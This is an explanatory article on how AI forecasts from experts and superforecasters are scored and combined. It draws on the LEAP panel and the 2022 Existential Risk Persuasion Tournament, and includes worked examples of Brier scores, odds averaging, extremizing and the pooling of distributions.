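# Combining expert and superforecaster judgements in AI forecasting and reporting uncertainty

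## Who are the experts and the superforecasters, and why ask both?

AI forecasting means making numerical predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, how many people will use them, and what benefit or harm will follow. Since 2022, several large exercises have asked experts and superforecasters the same questions. The experts are people who know the subject, such as AI researchers, economists, policy analysts and biosecurity specialists, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

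In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One early question was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The institute estimated the share in late 2024 at 0.27%, so both groups expected enormous growth. Averaged over six years, the share would slightly more than double each year to reach 20% and grow by about 76% a year to reach 8%, a moderate difference that compounds into a wide gap by 2030.

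### Reading and scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance that driverless taxis start running in a named city by December. The answer to the ride-hailing question is a number, so LEAP's organisers asked for quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. LEAP usually collects the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone who answers 8%, 20% and 35% thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be below 8%, a 50% chance that it will be below 20%, and a 25% chance that it will be above 35%.

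Those three figures are the experts' group medians, the middle answer for each percentile taken separately. The superforecasters' medians were 4%, 8% and 20%. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a set of forecasts or of a distribution. Experts' central estimates had an interquartile range of 10% to 40%, which measures how much the experts disagreed with one another. The 8% to 35% in the typical answer roughly indicates how unsure individual experts were.

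A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, meaning that the question is settled by a rule stated in advance. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

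Accurate forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and must also separate events that happen from those that do not. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven occur. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gives 90% to the seven events that occur and 10% to the three that do not. This forecaster is slightly underconfident but gets a better score, 0.01, because the forecasts separate the two groups.

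Murphy and colleagues score quantile forecasts with the S-score, a penalty equal to a share of the gap between forecast and outcome. At the 50th percentile the share is one-half, whether the forecast was too high or too low. At the 25th percentile it is three-quarters if the forecast was too high and one-quarter if it was too low, and at the 75th percentile these shares are reversed. The table adds up the penalties at the three percentiles for each group's typical answers under two invented outcomes.

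| Share of trips in 2030 (invented) | Experts: 8 / 20 / 35 | Superforecasters: 4 / 8 / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 + 4 + 5.75 = 10.75 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 30% | 5.5 + 5 + 1.25 = 11.75 | 6.5 + 11 + 7.5 = 25 |

The experts' wide range costs them something if growth is slow, and protects them if it is fast.

### How a person becomes a superforecaster

In these studies, a superforecaster is someone who earned the title in one of two ways. Most qualified through Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, ran from 2011. They finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of ACE, whose questions typically closed within weeks or months. Good Judgment Inc. chose the others from the most accurate users of Good Judgment Open, its public forecasting site. The LEAP panel includes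 60 superforecasters.

If the winners' one good year had been luck, their accuracy would have slipped back towards the average the following year. But Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which the winners stayed accurate through several years of geopolitical questions.

### How LEAP chose its experts

Expertise has no comparable test, so the result depends on whom the organisers decide to ask. LEAP's organisers wanted the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and they drew up lists for four communities:

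- computer scientists, mainly highly cited authors on AI and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences;
- economists, including highly cited writers on technology and growth and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists;
- industry staff, either contributors to leading AI models or technical employees of heavily funded AI companies;
- policy researchers at think tanks that work on AI.

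The organisers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others who met a minimum standard. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 from policy, 76 from computer science, 76 from industry and 68 from economics.

The four lists held about 4,000 names, and fewer than one in ten took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues therefore weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists in age, experience, affiliation and several other traits, and the main results hardly changed. This suggests that imbalances in those traits had little effect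 on the results, but weighting cannot correct for differences that weren't recorded. For example, people who agree to forecast may be more inclined to make bold predictions.

Each survey has five or six questions, each with background, a historical baseline where one exists, a resolution rule and a space for written reasons. The ride-hailing question counts only "Level 4" vehicles, which need no human intervention while driving themselves but may be confined to certain areas or conditions. The answer will come from company reports or, if those are insufficient, from the institute and at least three outside specialists. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. Despite careful wording, panellists read a question about AI in schools in opposite ways, and the organisers dropped it. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. The institute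 plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually, which will show whether individuals change their minds.

### What each group can claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The experts' claim rests on knowing why a technology works, what holds it back, and which recent results matter. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said this knowledge should count most in a field that changes so fast that only people at its frontier can follow it.

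Knowing the mechanisms is not enough to produce a numerical forecast, however. On the ride-hailing question, experts who gave high forecasts wrote that Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis, was more than doubling its service every year, and that more driving would yield more data and safer cars. Experts who gave low forecasts wrote that the service must be laboriously adjusted for each new city. Both effects are real, and the forecast depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each one.

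Superforecasters can claim measured skill at that weighing. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's authors, worked through the same question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He first checked the wording, including whether the definition of Level 4 might change and whether the baseline matched the way the question would resolve. Then he looked at how quickly other technologies had spread and settled on a doubling every year. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked why. An accident might bring a regulatory backlash, or Elon Musk might convert many existing cars to driverless taxis almost overnight. His medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, the results of doubling 0.27% three and six times. His 2030 median is much closer to the median expert's than to the median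 superforecaster's, so a person's group is a weak guide to their forecast.

Selection and incentives may bias experts' forecasts. People often enter a field because they expect it to matter, and some of LEAP's experts earn their living from AI. If this biased forecasts in a simple way, industry staff would forecast faster progress than economists. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert in pairs and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would give about 5%. The subgroups are small, so these comparisons could miss modest biases, and they cannot detect a bias shared by everyone who works on AI.

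Superforecasters' track record comes from other subjects and short horizons. Skill at judging whether a government will fall by March may or may not carry over to forecasting the state of AI in 2040. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters proved accurate in "regular times". Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025.

Refusals to take part also bias both samples. When Karger recruited for a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, three superforecasters told him that they did not find the threats credible and would rather do something else. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts had declined because they preferred to work on reducing the dangers. He thought this was the lesser problem, since the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies. Both kinds of refusal would make the two groups' views look closer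 than they are.

Karger therefore resists the idea that the truth must lie between the two groups' answers, since both could be too high or both too low. He recommends working through a decision with each group's numbers. If the choice is the same, the decision-maker doesn't need to settle which group to trust. If it changes, they know the decision depends on that unsettled question. This is a good reason to ask both groups even before anyone knows which is better.

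### Paying people to say what they believe

LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, regardless of their answers. It also awards prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, gives a simple example of a rule that fails this test, in which the score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, a person who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. With a belief of 70%, the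 expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%.

A proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honest forecasts if only the winners get money. A forecaster who needs to come first does better by taking an extreme position that might beat everyone than by giving a sensible answer close to everyone else's. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this danger for large prizes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same problem in Metaculus tournaments, and they also argue that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule is not proper. Their second criticism affects who counts as a superforecaster, because that site is one of the two routes to the title, but it doesn't affect the larger group from ACE.

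Questions about 2050 or 2100 cannot be scored yet. For the 2022 tournament, the institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, but a small payment due in 2100 would motivate no one, and nobody could collect a payment after human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good short-term proxies for such outcomes are hard to find. Also, when an unlikely event does not happen, Brier scores barely differ between forecasters, even if one gave it ten times the probability the other did. If one person says 3% and another says 0.3%, their scores are 0.0009 and 0.000009.

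One substitute is to pay people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions that did resolve. Participants rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both did better than a control group without such rewards. But if the group whose answers people must predict is wrong about 2100, the method rewards people for reproducing its mistake. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own beliefs on the longest-range questions without an accuracy reward, and were also paid to predict what the two groups would say.

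### The main exercises

The Forecasting Research Institute ran all four of these, alone or with partners.

- June to October 2022: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity; 38 of its 172 questions have known outcomes, by the count in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.
- By 2024: an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people, some alarmed and some sceptical, searched together for the source of their disagreement.
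- From June 2025: LEAP, which had asked a first-wave question again by its eighth wave, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.
- October 2025 to February 2026: the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

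## How are many forecasts turned into one?

LEAP collects hundreds of answers to each question, but readers usually see one number per group. When forecasters disagree, that number depends heavily on the rule for combining their answers. If five forecasters put the chance of an event by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, their median is 5%, but their average is 15.6%, about three times as high.

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of combining forecasts back to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that the plain average of a crowd's estimates was more accurate than the individual estimates. A 1989 survey of the evidence, quoted in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, found the results "virtually unanimous" that combining improves accuracy. But McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus on the best rule for combining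 forecasts and no theory that would identify it, so researchers compare rules by how well they perform.

Part of the gain from averaging is guaranteed. If the event does not happen, the five forecasters' Brier scores average 0.0586, while the average forecast of 15.6% scores 0.0243. If it happens, the figures are 0.7466 and 0.7123. The difference is 0.0343 either way, because it always equals the variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. The average forecast therefore scores better than a randomly picked forecaster would on average, although the best of the five may beat it.

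### Medians, means and odds

The median is the middle forecast when all are ranked by size, so it suits a group in which most people are roughly right and a few may be badly wrong. Its weakness is that extreme forecasts get no extra weight even when the reasons for them are good.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. It gives the correct probability if exactly one forecaster is right and each is equally likely to be that person. One high forecast can raise the mean a great deal. In the example, the 50% forecast supplies 10 of the mean's 15.6 percentage points. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls the equal-weight average the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts and cites a 1993 finding that it works at least as well as more elaborate rules.

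A third option is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n odds. Here the odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 0.0000027 and its fifth root is 0.077, which converts back to a probability of 0.077/1.077, or 7.2%. In this average, a step from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a step from 33% to 50%, since both double the odds.

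The geometric mean of odds is a natural choice for people who treat evidence as multiplying the odds, as Bayes' rule requires. If a new study doubles every forecaster's odds, the geometric mean doubles too, and the combined forecast rises from 7.2% to 13.3%. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on the order of the steps. It rises to 23.1% if the five forecasters double their odds before averaging, but to 27.0% if they average first. The drawback of the geometric mean is that it assumes small differences between tiny probabilities are meaningful. Someone who writes 0.01% instead of 1% may have thought hard about the difference, or may just have meant "very unlikely".

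*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar rule, the probit average. It converts each probability to a point on the normal curve, averages the points and converts back, which gives 8.5% in the example. The paper also tested trimming, where a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts is dropped before averaging. Dropping the 1% and the 50% in the example leaves three forecasts with a mean of 9%. The table shows how each rule's result changes when the highest forecast rises or the lowest falls.

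| Rule | Original five | 50% becomes 90% | 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| Probit average | 8.5% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 15.6% | 23.6% | 15.4% |

For unlikely events, the arithmetic mean gives an alarmed forecaster great influence and a dismissive one almost none. The geometric mean of odds responds to both, but a single forecast of 0% would force it to zero. Analysts therefore replace zeros with a small number, and the choice of number can matter. Satopää and colleagues replaced 0% with 1%. An earlier paper, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), used 0.01%. If the most dismissive of the five forecasters had answered 0%, the geometric mean would be 7.2% with the first replacement and 3.0% with the second.

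Trimming is based on the belief that extreme forecasts are mistakes. That is often reasonable, but on a question about a new technology, the person who forecasts 50% might be the only one who knows something important. Satopää and colleagues also point out that a single set of forecasts gives no principled way to decide how much to trim, and they recommend the plain probit average instead.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

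Whether outlying forecasts deserve influence depends on why people disagree. Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model, called BIN, to separate three possible reasons: bias, information and noise. They explain these with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

- Without any news, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This variation is information, because it follows the outcome.
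- A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. This is bias, a consistent error in one direction.
- A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also switch between 0% and 50%, but the changes have nothing to do with the outcome. This is noise.

Separating bias, information and noise requires many forecasts of many events. Bias shifts the average forecast away from the actual frequency of events, information makes forecasts move with outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

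Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved in the IARPA tournament that produced most of today's superforecasters. Removing all noise (inconsistency in the forecasts) would have cut Brier scores by about half, while removing bias and filling gaps in information would each have cut them by about a quarter. Superforecasters' Brier scores averaged 0.08, against 0.19 for people who worked alone without training. The model attributes about half of the difference it explains to lower noise, a third to lower bias and the rest to better information.

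Averaging also reduces noise. In the 2022 study, Satopää and colleagues found that this reduction improved the expected Brier score of untrained people's forecasts by 0.07. But averaging also worsened the score by 0.02, because the average had more bias and less information than a typical individual forecast. The extra bias arises because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. When the right answer is 3%, random errors have far more room above it than below it, so they pull the average towards 50%. Medians have less of this bias, and probit averages have almost none.

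All of these rules treat disagreement as noise around a common answer. If forecasters disagree because each knows something different, averaging loses part of that knowledge.

### When to push the combined forecast further

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) studied this loss in *Combining probability forecasts*. They proved that if two or more forecasters are each perfectly calibrated and their forecasts differ, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one forecast is miscalibrated. To see why, suppose that in the coin game Anna sees only the first toss and Ben only the second. Each says 50% after heads and 0% after tails.

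| Tosses | Anna | Ben | Average | Two heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Heads, tails | 50% | 0% | 25% | No |
| Tails, heads | 0% | 50% | 25% | No |
| Tails, tails | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

Anna and Ben are both calibrated, since each says 50% in two of the four cases and two heads come up in one of those two. But two heads never come up when the average of their forecasts is 25%, and always come up when it is 50%. The average isn't extreme enough because averaging doesn't combine their two pieces of evidence.

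Extremizing is meant to correct this by pushing the combined probability away from 50%. A common method is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, an average forecast of 70%, whose odds are 2.33, becomes 84.5%. This is exactly right for two people who both started at 50%, saw independent pieces of evidence and each arrived at 70%, because each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33 and the two together multiply them by 5.44.

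But if Anna and Ben had both seen the first toss, they would always agree, and their average would already be calibrated. Raising their 50% to 80% would make it worse. Extremizing would also be a mistake if two people reached 70% after reading the same article, since the second forecast contains no new evidence. Extremizing to recover lost information therefore makes sense only when forecasters hold different information, and the right amount depends on how little their information overlaps.

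The push also depends on where the forecasters started. Suppose that the two people at 70% had started from 90%. Each has then seen evidence against the event, and both pieces together should bring the forecast down to 38%. For n forecasters with independent evidence, the general formula multiplies their odds together and divides by the starting odds raised to the power n − 1. So the push should be away from the shared starting point, which is not always 50%.

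For rare events, the choice of starting point can greatly change the answer. The geometric mean of odds for the five forecasters was 7.2%. Doubling its distance from 50% in log odds gives 0.6%. If all five had started from a base rate of 1%, their forecasts would on average be evidence that the event is more likely than usual, and doubling the distance from 1% would give 37%. There is no agreed base rate for a question such as the risk of an AI catastrophe.

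*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) shows how serious this gap can be by comparing the squared error of someone who sees only the forecasts with that of someone who has all the evidence. If nothing is known about the evidence, no rule for combining the forecasts can guarantee a difference below 0.25, the same limit anyone can guarantee by always answering 50%. For example, if an event happens exactly when two coin tosses differ, a forecaster who sees one toss can only say 50%, but two forecasters who each see a different toss together know the answer. With many forecasters who receive separate evidence of the same kind, the best possible guarantee also approaches 0.25 unless the starting probability is known.

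These are worst cases. When one of two forecasters knows everything the other knows and more, a good rule limits the gap to at most about 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the simple average. Still, the result shows that no formula can determine from the forecasts alone how much the forecasters know between them.

Tests on real forecasts support a cautious use of extremizing. Satopää and colleagues tested a rule that estimates how much of the disagreement between forecasters is noise, then usually pushes the probit average away from an assumed starting point, which was 50% in their tests. It was the most accurate overall of the statistical rules that need no record of past performance. It did worse than the plain probit average for crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, who had already shared their information. At longer horizons, which were up to two months on questions open for no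 more than 180 days, it helped mainly because individual forecasts were too close to 50%, and much less because it combined separate knowledge. People who forecast AI read many of the same papers, company reports and benchmark results, so strongly extremizing a forecast for 2040 needs better support than these tests provide.

### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

When a question asks for a quantity, an analyst can average the forecasters' distributions in two simple ways. The first is to average the probabilities they gave that the outcome falls below each possible value, which produces a pooled distribution. The second is to average the values they gave for each percentile.

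Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show that averaging experts' percentiles can give a very different result from averaging their probabilities. In their example, one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that covers both ranges, with half of its probability from each expert.

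Averaging quantiles makes sense if everyone is describing the same uncertainty and they disagree because noise shifts their answers up or down. Pooling makes sense if one expert's view of the world is right and nobody knows whose. Cooke and colleagues call quantile averaging for distributions "a very common and rather severe mistake", because the resulting ranges were far too narrow in earlier tests. They note that Lichtendahl and colleagues had recommended it in 2013.

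The choice can also affect the central estimate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. A few very high answers can raise an average of medians, but in a pooled distribution they only add some probability at the high end.

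Pooling has the opposite weakness to quantile averaging. The pooled distribution can be too wide even when every forecaster is calibrated, because its spread includes the distance between forecasters' central estimates as well as their individual uncertainty. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes several corrections. One, from *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 changes nothing, while setting both to 2 turns a cumulative probability p into 3p² − 2p³. This narrows the distribution by moving 10% to 2.8% and 90% to 97.2%. The parameters have to be estimated from past forecasts with known outcomes, and long-range AI forecasting has few of these.

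If individual forecasters are overconfident, though, a wide pool may be appropriate, because its extra width partly makes up for their ranges being too narrow. Cooke and colleagues looked at 530 experts from many fields and found that a standard statistical test would reject the ranges of about three-quarters of them as inaccurate.

### Weighting by past performance

Equal weights also ignore differences in skill. Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, usually called Cooke's method or the Classical Model. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question of interest and for about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

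If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The method compares these shares with the actual ones. The accuracy score is the p-value of a statistical test, which is the chance that an accurate expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed (Nane and Cooke, 2024, *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*).

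An expert who answers ten questions, with five true answers on each side of the median and none outside the range, gets an accuracy score of 0.55. An overconfident expert with three true answers below the range, three above it and two in each of the middle intervals gets 0.0018. The method multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. The product is the expert's weight in the pool, but experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold can get no weight. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles the information score, so narrow ranges cannot make up for a 300-fold difference in accuracy. In practice, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

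Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies with 580 calibration questions. They set the weights with 80% of the questions in each study and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted combinations had slightly lower statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting, but their narrower distributions more than offset this. The advantage was greatest in studies where the method gave all the weight to the best expert.

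Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which would make no difference to the pattern if everyone were equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

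For central estimates, most of the improvement came from asking experts for full distributions and pooling them. Errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 65% and 46%. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 shows that performance weights improved on equal weights by only about 13%. The comparison may also favour performance weighting, because it used the same questions that set the weights.

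Experts' weights can also depend heavily on which calibration questions are used. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 from the 16 calibration questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%. Nane and Cooke found that the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in that study, while the choice of expert explained 2%. They also found that weights based on a different scoring rule could perform competitively with Cooke's. McAndrew and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that advanced methods usually improve only slightly on equal weights.

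Good calibration questions for long-range AI forecasts are as hard to find as other short-term proxies. An expert who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into the economy of 2040.

### Two groups of unequal size

All of these rules treat forecasters as one group, but AI surveys have two groups of different sizes, experts and superforecasters. In a hypothetical survey of 231 experts and 55 superforecasters, experts make up 81% of the total, so the merged median will stay close to theirs. Even if every superforecaster answered below every expert, the merged median would fall only to the 38th percentile of the experts' answers.

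On the ride-hailing question, the experts' central estimates had a median of 20% and a 25th percentile of 10%. With these group sizes, the merged median would be between 10% and 20%, probably around 15%. Even if all the superforecasters cut their forecasts to 1%, the merged median would not move any further. A reader who saw only this figure could not tell that the superforecasters' median was 8%.

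Another approach is to summarise each group first and then average the two summaries. The table shows the results for the medians of 20% and 8%. In the last two rows, each group's weight is inversely proportional to its expected squared error. These weights are best if neither group is biased and their errors are unrelated.

| Weighting | Experts | Superforecasters | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
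| Equal weight per person | 81% | 19% | 17.7% |
| Equal weight per group | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| By accuracy, experts' squared error half as large | 67% | 33% | 16% |
| By accuracy, superforecasters' squared error half as large | 33% | 67% | 12% |

If each person's forecast gets equal weight, the result depends on how many people are recruited from each group. Recruiting another 200 experts with the same opinions would raise the forecast, even though nobody had learned anything new about driverless cars. Giving each group equal weight avoids this, but gives each superforecaster about four times the influence of an expert. Equal weight per group is a reasonable default when there is no good evidence about which group is more accurate on the subject.

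Weighting the two groups by accuracy makes sense in principle, but the weights should come from how each group's combined forecast has performed on similar AI questions. Individual scores from geopolitical tournaments would probably give superforecasters too much weight. A superforecaster's individual advantage comes largely from low noise, and taking the median or mean of 231 experts removes much of the experts' noise too. The gap between the two groups' combined forecasts should therefore be smaller than the gap between a typical superforecaster and a typical expert.

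For unlikely events, the rule for combining the two groups' forecasts also matters. If experts say 5% and superforecasters say 0.5%, equal weights give 2.75% with the arithmetic mean and 1.6% with the geometric mean of odds. The median also gives 2.75%, because the median of two numbers is their arithmetic mean.

### What LEAP publishes

LEAP avoids the problem by reporting a separate median for each group. Within the expert group, though, Murphy and colleagues give each of the four kinds of expert a quarter of the total weight. Because the panel has many more policy researchers than economists, each policy researcher has a little over half the weight of an economist, before other adjustments.

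They make an exception for questions where each person divides 100% among several outcomes, because the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people give slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60. The medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 70%, while the averages are 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 100%. LEAP therefore uses averages for its question about the pace of AI progress by 2030, on which experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute did the same in spring 2026 for a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% probability that AI will rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040, and superforecasters gave 34%. A few extreme answers can move an average much more than a median, which matters when comparing these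 figures with LEAP's medians.

For forecasts of quantities, Murphy and colleagues also build a pooled distribution. They fit a smooth curve to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, then average the curves using the same weights as before. One question was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The pooled range is wider because it also includes the disagreement between experts.

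Murphy and colleagues use the pool to describe the full range of expert opinion. They warn, citing Ranjan and Gneiting, that it is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. They add that its tails may be less reliable. Nobody on the panel gave a percentile below the 25th or above the 75th, so the pool's probability of an extreme outcome depends heavily on the type of curve the researchers chose.

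## Does discussion bring the two groups together?

Every rule for combining forecasts is applied to answers people have already given. Forecasters can also discuss the questions first, in the hope that each side will learn what the other knows and they will disagree less. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, such as the risk of human extinction from AI. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two sides closer, according to Morris, who wrote about the tournament's lessons with the Forecasting Research Institute.

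### The 2022 tournament

Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Hadshar, in another of the institute's summaries, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so that summary's two totals must be swapped.

The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. The organisers approached people in universities, industry and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to spread the word. Research assistants then checked which of about 500 applicants were experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the group was a convenience sample, which does not represent any wider population of experts.

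The participants worked on an online platform in four stages:

1. They made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

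Participants also explained their reasoning at each stage, writing more than five million words in total. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Every participant forecast the chances of catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the final median forecasts for AI from Hadshar's summary.

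| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100, although the gap in percentage points grows. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so a few people could have noticeably shifted the experts' median.

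The experts did not give higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger pointed out that the historical record provides a base rate for such events. There is no such record of extinctions from nuclear war, for which nuclear experts gave 0.5% and superforecasters 0.07%.

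Between the first private forecasts and the last stage, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, a slight move away from the experts. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

Karger doubts that even this change shows persuasion. The change is statistically significant by a standard test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the participants had been talking to one another for months. News about AI may also have affected everyone. Dropouts complicate the comparison too, since a reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger thought that those who left would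 not have changed their minds much if they had stayed.

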